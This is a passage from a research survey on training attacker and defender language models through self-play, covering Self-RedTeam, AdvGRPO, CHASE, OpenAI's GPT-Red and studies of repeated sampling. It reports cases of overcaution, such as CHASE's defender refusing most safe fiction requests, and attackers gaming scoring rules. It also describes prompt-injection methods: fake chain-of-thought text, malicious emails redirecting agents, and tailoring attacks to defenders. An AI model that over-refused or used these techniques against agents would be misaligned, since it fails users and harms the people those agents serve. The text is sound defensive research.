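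Paulus and colleagues got weaker results when they tested Self-RedTeam. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced PAIR's success from 45.0% to 37.2% in their tests, whereas Liu, Jiang and colleagues report a fall from 30.5% to 18.5%. Paulus and colleagues also trained a Llama version with the public code. It answered only 72.8% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. Self-play without the optional SFT caused a similar drop in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Paulus and colleagues may have left that step out.

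### Why GRPO looked unstable

In joint training, each player's rewards depend on an opponent that is also changing. A new attack can suddenly fill the defender's training batch, and a defender that overcorrects may forget how to handle older attacks or start refusing benign requests. The attacker then adjusts to that overcorrection. If one player gets far ahead, the samples in each GRPO group tend to get the same reward, so the other player stops learning.

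Paulus and colleagues saw large swings in reward when they tried GRPO in AdvGame, and the defender's performance declined during training. HarmBench attacks succeeded against the GRPO-trained defender 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the defender from their preferred version, which uses DPO.

The DPO version needs a judge only to choose the better of two replies, while the GRPO version relies on numerical scores, which are harder to assign consistently. The DPO version also generates its training conversations with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so the opponent changes more gradually. This averaging is harder to use with GRPO, which is designed to learn from the current model's own attempts.

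Removing either feature from the DPO version made it about as vulnerable as the GRPO version, or more so. Attack success on HarmBench rose to 14.1% when the judge scored replies individually and to 19.9% without the moving average. Much of GRPO's apparent weakness could therefore come from the scoring and the rapidly changing opponent. Paulus and colleagues suggest that better tuning or rewards might help GRPO, and they don't claim that it always fails. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses GRPO for both players, freezing one while it updates the other.

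### Separate rewards in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues made GRPO work with a method they call AdvGRPO. They first train the attacker alone, then alternate updates between separate attacker and defender models. When both start untrained, the defender soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones.

The attacker earns two main rewards. One is based on how harmful and relevant the target's reply is, and the other on the prompt's coherence, faithfulness to the goal and use of the assigned strategy. The second reward can guide the attacker even when the target refuses every request. The defender earns one reward for resisting harmful requests and another for helping with benign ones.

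Adding the attacker's rewards before standardising them can hide the more important one. Suppose four prompts score 0, 0.2, 0 and 0 for the target's replies, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 for their own quality. The sums are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, which give advantages of about 1.21, −0.73, 0.73 and −1.21. The update would discourage the second prompt, the only one that made progress against the target.

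AdvGRPO standardises each channel within the group before combining them, a technique called Group reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO):

advantage = standardised sum of (weight × standardised reward in each channel)

With equal weights, the inner sums in the example are about 0.60, 0.56, 0.21 and −1.36, so training now reinforces the second prompt. The outer standardisation covers the whole batch. The drawback is that GRPO now magnifies small differences in each channel separately.

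Each group of the defender's replies belongs to either the harmful or the benign channel, so there are no competing rewards to combine within a group. Separate normalisation probably helps the defender mainly by giving it a better attacker to train against.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version three times. Every run remained stable, including those without GDPO. Without GDPO, the average success of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 14.9 points. Starting with an untrained attacker had a similar effect. With only three runs per version, the size of either component's benefit is very uncertain. Their detailed scoring guides and their judge, GPT-4.1, may explain some of the difference from AdvGame's results with GRPO, but these experiments didn't test either.

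The next table compares defenders built from Qwen2.5 7B. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Benign WildJailbreak answered | Benign XSTest answered | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, tested by Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% | 82.4% | 29.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 25.9 |
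| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 30.7 |
| Original, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.3 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 29.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 31.3 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues present AdvGRPO's XSTest result as an advantage over the other two methods. But they took the other methods' scores from Paulus and colleagues, in whose tests the original model scored only 82.4%. No method changed XSTest compliance by more than about two points from the original model's score in the same set of tests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also barely changed.

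The larger attacker produced a more robust AdvGRPO defender, but that defender refused 11.2% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, up from 0.8% for the original model. AdvGame refused 5.6% and resisted WildJailbreak and DAN attacks better.

AdvGRPO's defender may be weak against DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks written by people, because its attacker used too narrow a range of attacks. The attacks converged on a few framings even though the defender kept changing. One technique kept the randomness of the attacker's word choices stable but did not change its dominant strategy. Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed more varied, perhaps because it rewrote thousands of different requests, half of them benign. *Active Attacks* periodically safety-trains the target to push the attacker from easy attacks to harder ones.

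### CHASE's hundred benign prompts

*CHASE* reports that a single training cycle cut the mean StrongREJECT score by 43.2% across five attack methods and two sets of harmful requests, with no false refusals. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the attacker first, then trained the defender on the attacker's successful prompts. They gave the attacker no example jailbreaks, and its reward was its success at avoiding refusal multiplied by its faithfulness to the original request.

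GRPO learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same reward. This was a problem for the defender because it refused nearly all plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all the attacker's rewritten ones. GRPO still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many replies, kept the best refusals and used them for SFT, along with benign examples from the public Alpaca dataset.

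The claim of no false refusals rests on 100 other prompts from Alpaca. Zero refusals in 100 is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 3% on such prompts. A more serious problem is that these ordinary requests resemble the benign training data and look nothing like jailbreaks. The defender answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe but suspicious-looking prompts. It answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy, but only 8% of safe requests set in contexts such as games and fiction. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Paulus and colleagues reported 84.4%.

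The defender also became less capable in general. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities got worse.

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests is an acceptable drawback because so many jailbreaks use fiction. They believe the defender succeeds against unfamiliar attacks because it learned to recognise the deeper patterns that attacks share. But its refusals suggest another possible explanation, since a model that rejects most fictional framings would block many jailbreaks even if it couldn't tell which requests are harmful. Their comparison with the PAIR-trained copy can't show which explanation is right because it includes only attack scores.

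Tests with attacks written in advance also made the defender look more robust than it was. On a standard benchmark, stored PAIR attacks never succeeded against it. When the researchers ran PAIR live on requests from the same benchmark, the defender refused 11% of the time, the same rate as the original model. Its StrongREJECT score still fell by 20% because its replies were less convincing and specific.

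Two further cycles of training brought the total reduction in the mean score to 66.1% and then 76.0%. The attacker avoided refusal more often in each cycle, but the replies it got became less useful. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no tests of these later defenders on benign prompts, so the lower scores may partly be due to the defenders refusing even more broadly.

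## GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker

The largest defender in those academic studies had 14 billion parameters and trained on single-message attacks. OpenAI has used joint training to protect its own production models, which browse the web, read email and edit code for their users. Anyone who can write text that such a model will read can try to redirect it, so OpenAI has focused on prompt injection.

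### The attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI had already built an attacker for one product, the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used RL to train a language model to write prompt injections. The model could test drafts in a simulator before submitting one. The simulator ran the browser agent on each draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so its attacker had more information to learn from than an outside attacker would.

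An attack could take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker received no feedback on whether it had succeeded until the end. OpenAI chose RL partly because it can learn from such rare and delayed rewards. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained the agent against them, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

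### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, attacks many kinds of agent. OpenAI started it from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety RL run. They mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay honest and remain good at following instructions and working interactively on code.

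OpenAI made most of the training scenarios from ordinary tasks that it uses to teach its models useful skills. When the defender calls a tool, the training program pauses it and lets the attacker edit part of the result, such as the body of an email or a section of a web page. OpenAI can therefore create new attack scenarios whenever it adds a new kind of task for its production models.

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it may edit. It can't change the user's configuration files or other trusted material. In some scenarios it has to deliver the attack as an image made with OpenAI's image generator. If the image replaces a document the defender needs, it must still contain the facts required for the original task.

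### A round of self-play

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. A mix of programs and language models checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
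5. The program inserts the valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. RL updates both models.

Without the validity check, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as the way a search tool formats its results. The defender would then train on attacks that could never happen. In some scenarios the check also limits the attack's length. Wallace and colleagues report, based on reading examples, that the check is highly effective.

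The check covers the attack but not the scoring rule, which can also be flawed. In one direct-injection scenario, the defender's instructions forbade emojis and symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Training on such attacks could teach the defender about the scoring program's quirks as well as real attacks.

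The defender's reward for completing its task discourages a kind of over-refusal. An agent that ignored every email would resist all injections sent by email, but it would fail whenever the user asked it to summarize the inbox.

### Why one defender is not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by including many defenders, especially ones that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack.

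As a simplified example of why this helps, suppose an attack works 60% of the time on one defender. An attacker that always faces this defender can repeat the attack and earn an average reward of 0.6. Now suppose there are nine defenders, and the attack works 60% of the time on three of them but never on the other six. If the attacker faces each defender equally often, repeating the attack earns an average of only 0.2. To get back to 0.6, the attacker has to test each defender and choose an attack that suits its weaknesses.

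Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many succeeded only on some of the others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. The defenders were frozen during training, so this variety came from the number of defenders, not from changes in them.

In a separate series of experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker jointly with a smaller defender on conflicts between developer and user instructions. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, then dipped as the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override the instructions appeared early, and more complex attacks emerged later. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. This makes it unlikely that the two models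 were just cycling through the same strategies, a possibility that the equilibrium argument for academic self-play can't rule out. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse than jointly trained ones against defenders they hadn't trained on, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

Defenders trained against a learning attacker also improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen attacker, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts. But most of the tests comparing these defenders use attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers. Those attacks probably resemble the ones in self-play training more than the ones a frozen attacker produces, which gives the self-play defenders an advantage.

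### The reward for refusal jailbreaks

A jailbreak may produce anything from a vague hint to complete instructions, so Wallace and colleagues use a rubric to score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible for that policy violation. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or by giving only safe help.

Two filters make the score harder to exploit. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to transform it, for example by translating it. The reply to such an attack might score very high even though the user learned nothing new from it. The second rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

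Neither filter corrects for over-refusal, so OpenAI has to rely on its other training tasks to keep the model helpful.

### 84% against 13%

OpenAI's best-known result compares GPT-Red with human attackers. The human results come from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. OpenAI built its own copy of the contest, with scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

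Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model they had trained to make GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over humans therefore comes from testing and revising, which a model can do without attack training. The training also helped, because GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 for the same number of trial runs, and it tended to make more of them.

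The human contestants could also test and revise their attacks, but GPT-Red could test more and learn more from each test. Contestants saw the target's reply to each attempt and could change their attack before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. The contestants worked through a web page and got no verdict until they submitted, whereas GPT-Red's testing tool can return a judge's feedback on every draft. GPT-Red can also write a program that tries many variants at once.

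It is also unclear what the 13% measures. It is higher than the share of attempts that succeeded against any model in the contest, which was at most 8.5%. But it seems too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later assembled 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine for each pairing of a model with a scenario. Contestants must therefore have succeeded in at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings, or 56%. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break than the average model, but a drop from 56% to 13% would be surprising.

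Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average ASR, so 13% is more likely to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. If so, OpenAI compared a typical attack from a large group of contestants with the attack GPT-Red chose after a search. The contestants varied widely in skill and effort, and a few had a disproportionate effect on the results. A team of the best contestants, working only on GPT-5.1, would be a much stronger opponent.

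In 34 of the contest's scenarios, the target's final reply also had to give the user no sign of the attack. Many otherwise successful attacks may have failed this requirement, so the comparison is fair only if OpenAI's copy kept it.

Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack a person invented and has it look for all the variations.

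### A vending machine and a coding agent

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working business. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do real jobs, had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent called Vendy. Vendy chats with customers on Slack, tracks stock, orders products and sets prices. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

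GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation, then used them on the live machine, where it achieved all three goals. It had a description of Vendy and a simulation that closely matched it, which few outsiders would have, though OpenAI presents the trial as a test against a real system that the attacker knew only partially. The trial is good evidence that attacks developed on a close copy can work on the real system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the result.

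The best evidence that training improved GPT-Red comes from a test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, each tried to make a Codex agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios. Both could move between scenarios and use what they learned in one to attack the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Both had the same tools, so GPT-Red's extra training is the obvious explanation. The size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker.

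### The effect on GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI added its attacks to the RL training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained earlier models on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The most striking improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which injected text imitates the target's reasoning so that the target treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. They credit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), with discovering the attack concurrently. They added this credit after another team told MIT Technology Review that it had devised a very similar attack for a hackathon OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that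 GPT-Red found its version before that team first described theirs in a blog post.

The comparison with GPT-5.1 doesn't isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks, because GPT-5.6 also differs in many other ways, including general ability. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without those attacks would measure that effect more clearly.

The other results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the choice of attacks. Lower figures mean a more robust model.

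| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, tested live | 3.77% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks for older models.

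The last row reports the hardest test of whether the training carries over to new attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset for each kind of task, such as web search, and left coding agents out of this training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. Some of the remaining failures are labeling or scoring errors, so even a perfect defender might not reach 100%.

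The 3.77% figure is for Sol, one of three models in the GPT-5.6 family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists similar rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates are not directly comparable to the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, the 84% is a share of scenarios, while the GPT-5.6 rates are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including those before it found a successful attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that an attacker with hundreds or thousands of tries can still succeed many times, even if the rate per attempt is low.

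GPT-5.6 also had an advantage in these tests because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts during the test, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. Yin and colleagues' best attacker succeeded on 18.3% of its attempts against Terra, over five times OpenAI's figure, although their benchmark is different and may be easier for an attacker.

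OpenAI ran its tests without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often than in these tests. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities, and it attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests. The announcement includes no scores for either claim.

### Weaker on conversations and jailbreaks

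Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's training included less practice with images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks of the model's content policy than with other kinds of attack. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that require back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the results looked very promising but that human expertise would remain important. She thought it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

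The improvement against injections doesn't seem to have carried over to jailbreaks. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested them with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes the models as about as robust as recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive, and it ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, whereas it had used high reasoning for the injection tests. Still, a large gain in jailbreak resistance should have been visible.

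Nearly all these results come from OpenAI's own tests of its own models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody else can repeat the tests with the same attacker. According to TechRepublic, only independent testing can establish how well the gains carry over to other applications.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections, so the direct test is now of little use for evaluating future models.

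OpenAI also reports that Astra refused a high proportion of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, which were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training. This is better evidence that robustness carries over to new attackers than a test with familiar attackers would be. However, OpenAI credits new training techniques in general, so it isn't clear how much GPT-Red contributed.

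Another prompt injection test relied less on OpenAI's own attackers. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the human contest, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests on both models. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which was tested with its safeguards on.

Gray Swan also found that Astra is harder to hijack, but the improvement was much smaller than in OpenAI's test. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% in OpenAI's test, a factor of 18, but only by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. The different ways of counting explain little of this gap. If every attempt in OpenAI's test had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would fall from about 44% to 3%, a factor of 14. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against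 attackers like the one in its test, so they improve most on the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write.

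## How much training adds to repeated sampling

GPT-Red's lead over human attackers came partly from trying many drafts, which a model not trained to attack can also do. Measuring what training adds requires giving both kinds of attacker the same number of attempts at the same targets. OpenAI found that GPT-Red beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 under these conditions, but only OpenAI can run that test. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Red-TTT*, using an attacker that anyone can download.

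### One attempt and 120

Their attacker is always a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, used in three ways. In the first, the untrained model is just asked to write a jailbreak. The second uses Jailbreak-R1, which is the model after SFT and RL. In the third, the untrained model follows a hand-designed procedure called ReNeLLM. The model rewords the harmful request in a few randomly chosen ways, and a program puts the result into a ready-made scene.

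Each version got either one or 120 independent attempts at each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Untrained, 1 attempt | Jailbreak-R1, 1 attempt | Rewriting, 1 attempt | Untrained, 120 attempts | Jailbreak-R1, 120 attempts | Rewriting, 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 12.5% | 49.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
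| GPT-oss-20B | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 56.0% |
| Average | 5.5% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 61.4% | 68.3% |

Training helped at both budgets, but repeated sampling alone helped more than training alone. The untrained attacker achieved nearly four times as many goals with 120 attempts as Jailbreak-R1 did with one. If Hu and colleagues had compared 120 attempts by the trained attacker with one by the untrained attacker, training would have seemed to add 56 percentage points, but more than half of that gain would have come from sampling.

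The trained attacker's lead grows from about 5 points to 23 as the number of attempts rises. The success rate after one attempt measures the average chance of success, whereas the rate after 120 shows how many goals have more than a tiny chance. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt on a goal succeeds within 120 attempts about 70% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance about 11% of the time. The untrained attacker missed 62% of the goals, so its chance per attempt on most of them was probably well under 1%. Training seems to have raised many of these chances enough to produce occasional successes, which barely change the single-attempt rate. Against Llama 3 8B, Jailbreak-R1 was three goals behind after one attempt and 31 ahead after 120.

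The untrained attacker can catch up if it has enough attempts. Hu and colleagues gave it up to 2,048 attempts per goal against Llama 3 8B. It needed roughly 2,000 to reach a 66% success rate, about what Jailbreak-R1 reached with 120. They ran this test on only one target and don't claim the ratio would hold for other targets.

Some of what training adds may be willingness to write attacks. Hu and colleagues looked closely at two goals on which the untrained attacker failed 120 times, and found it refusing to write the attack. They don't report how often it refused. A model with neither attack training nor safety training would be a better baseline, because it would separate willingness to attack from skill.

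The rewriting procedure, which involved no training, did better than Jailbreak-R1 on three of the four targets and was behind by only five goals on the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People who know what tends to work can therefore write a procedure that does at least as well as this RL attacker. However, somebody has to invent the procedure, and a developer can train a model to resist it once it is public.

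Reading feedback on earlier attempts didn't help the untrained attacker. With the same budget of 120, PAIR averaged 13.8% success and TAP 10.5%, far below independent sampling. A model this small may be poor at working out why an attempt failed. But when Hu and colleagues updated the attacker's weights during the attack, success rose in all twelve combinations of attacker and target. It averaged 57.3% for the untrained attacker, 79.0% for Jailbreak-R1 and 80.9% for the rewriting procedure, so training beforehand had left much room for improvement.

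All these numbers depend on a judge, and each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Hu and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, re-score the untrained attacker's selected replies under the same instructions. The average for one attempt hardly changed, at 5.1%, but the average for 120 attempts fell from 38.1% to 25.3%. They didn't re-score Jailbreak-R1 or the rewriting procedure without adaptation, so it is unclear how much of either one's lead would remain with the second judge.

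### When variety matters more than skill

Training can also make an attacker worse when it gets many attempts. Suppose a trained attacker always succeeds on half of the goals and never on the others, while an untrained one has a 5% chance on every goal. With one attempt per goal, the trained attacker is ten times as successful. With 120 attempts per goal, it still achieves only half of the goals, while the untrained one achieves nearly all of them.

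Jailbreak-R1 showed no sign of this problem at 120 attempts, perhaps because its training rewards variety. An attacker rewarded only for success is more at risk. In Tava's experiment, variety was at least 75% of the untrained attacker's at the checks after rounds 4 and 8, but it had fallen below that level in all three runs by round 12, while success was still rising. A tester who plans to make many attempts per goal might therefore do better with an earlier version of the attacker, although Tava did not test this.

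### Which parts of the setup matter

Jailbreak-R1 combines several stages and rewards, so its lead over the untrained model doesn't show which of them RL depends on most. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) changed the parts of a simpler system one at a time. Their system uses RL to train a small network that chooses among five ways to rewrite a prompt, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The system is closer to a rewriting procedure that learns the order of its steps than to an attacker model.

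The targets were four open-weight models with one to four billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reply was close in meaning to a reference answer and contained no refusal phrase. The table compares a reward given only for success with a graded reward for similarity to the reference.

| Target | Request sent unchanged | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
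| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards and longer episodes, in which the system can make more rewrites before starting again, contribute most to success. The results for individual models are mixed. Graded rewards worked better against the two Llama models, but the all-or-nothing reward did better by 17 points against Qwen and 10 against Tiny Aya. Allowing up to 50 rewrites instead of five helped against Llama, made little difference against Tiny Aya and hurt against Qwen.

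The researchers suggest that graded rewards help against the Llama models because those models refuse more often. Against easier targets, a graded reward can lead the attacker to elicit replies that resemble the reference but aren't real successes. Further experiments support the explanation about refusals. When the researchers made success rarer by adding classifiers that screened prompts and replies, the graded reward performed best in every combination they tried.

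PPO and double deep Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each possible choice, gave similar results. A bonus for reaching a similarity threshold didn't help. Adding five more kinds of rewrite made the system less successful, even though it could have ignored them. This was probably because it had more choices to explore with the same amount of training. Training on 20 harmful questions worked better than training on five or on all 520.

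The experiment is less informative about how much the learning itself adds. The control sent each request unchanged, so it had neither the rewriting nor the repeated tries. A fairer control would have chosen rewrites at random for the same number of steps. It might have done well, since ReNeLLM also chooses its rewrites at random. The result for longer episodes doesn't isolate the effect of learning either, because a longer episode also allows more attempts.

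### The cost of training

A trained attacker has already sent many prompts to a target before its attempts are counted. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included these training queries in an equal-budget comparison for prompt injection. Its own method involves no training. It has Gemini 3.1 Pro study a ranked list of earlier injections and write a better one, for six rounds per goal. The paper gave four earlier methods the same number of runs against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Two of these, PISmith and RL-Hammer, use RL to train an attacker model, and had to do all their training within that budget.

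With no defence in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the best earlier method in 23.1%. Against PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspected injections, the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%. AutoDojo was the strongest attack against all but two defences, tying with PISmith on one and losing on the other.

The budget of six rounds over all 389 test cases came to about 2,300 attempts, which is very small for RL. PISmith's published training schedule on this benchmark uses about 45,000. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained both RL attackers on their full published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, but AutoDojo still did best against eight defences.

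This is a good result for search with a strong model, but it doesn't show that training is wasteful. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than the RL attackers, which have four and eight billion parameters. AutoDojo also refined its injections on the same cases it was scored on, while PISmith's full training used a separate part of the benchmark. And AutoDojo's starting examples included injections from RL-Hammer, so it benefited from an attacker that someone else had trained.

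Training is a fixed cost, which pays off once

number of goals × attempts saved per goal > training queries

PISmith used 45,000 attempts in training, and Jailbreak-R1 saved about 1,900 attempts per goal against Llama 3 8B. As a rough estimate from these two figures, training would save more attempts than it used after about two dozen goals. The estimate combines different attackers and different kinds of attack, and it leaves out the computing needed to update the weights. Still, it may help explain why search suits someone with a handful of goals, while a developer who tests thousands on every new model may prefer to train an attacker. The developer saves most if the same attacker also works on the next model.

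### Transfer to new targets

Jailbreak-R1's training evidently helped against models it hadn't trained on. Two of the targets in the Red-TTT comparison, GPT-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came out after Guo and colleagues published Jailbreak-R1 in June 2025. With 120 attempts, Jailbreak-R1 beat the untrained attacker by 19.5 points on GPT-oss-20B and 31.5 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and by 15.5 and 26.5 points on the two older targets.

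The choice of training target still matters. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trained only on a GPT-oss model did well against Qwen2.5 7B but less well against Llama 3.1 8B. Training on two model families together gave the best transfer to Qwen, a third family, where the attacker succeeded on 89.6% of first attempts. It averaged 85.9% on the two families it was trained on, so Qwen may be an easier target.

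Yin and colleagues used transfer to solve the cold-start problem. They trained a single attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, ending with GPT-5.6-Luna and then GPT-5.6-Terra. After the last stage of training, the attacker succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases.

Training the attacker against a series of models worked only if the attacker could already succeed sometimes against the next model in the series. When Yin and colleagues replaced the first model with another easy one, success within ten attempts against Luna fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. When they left Luna out of the series, success against Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%.

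The finished attacker also worked against six models it had never trained on, including GPT-6-Luna, where it succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases. Its success rate against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 35.5%, which rose to 82.3% after further training on that model. An attacker that transfers can therefore reveal weaknesses in a new model without further training, but its success rate may be far below what it could reach with that training.

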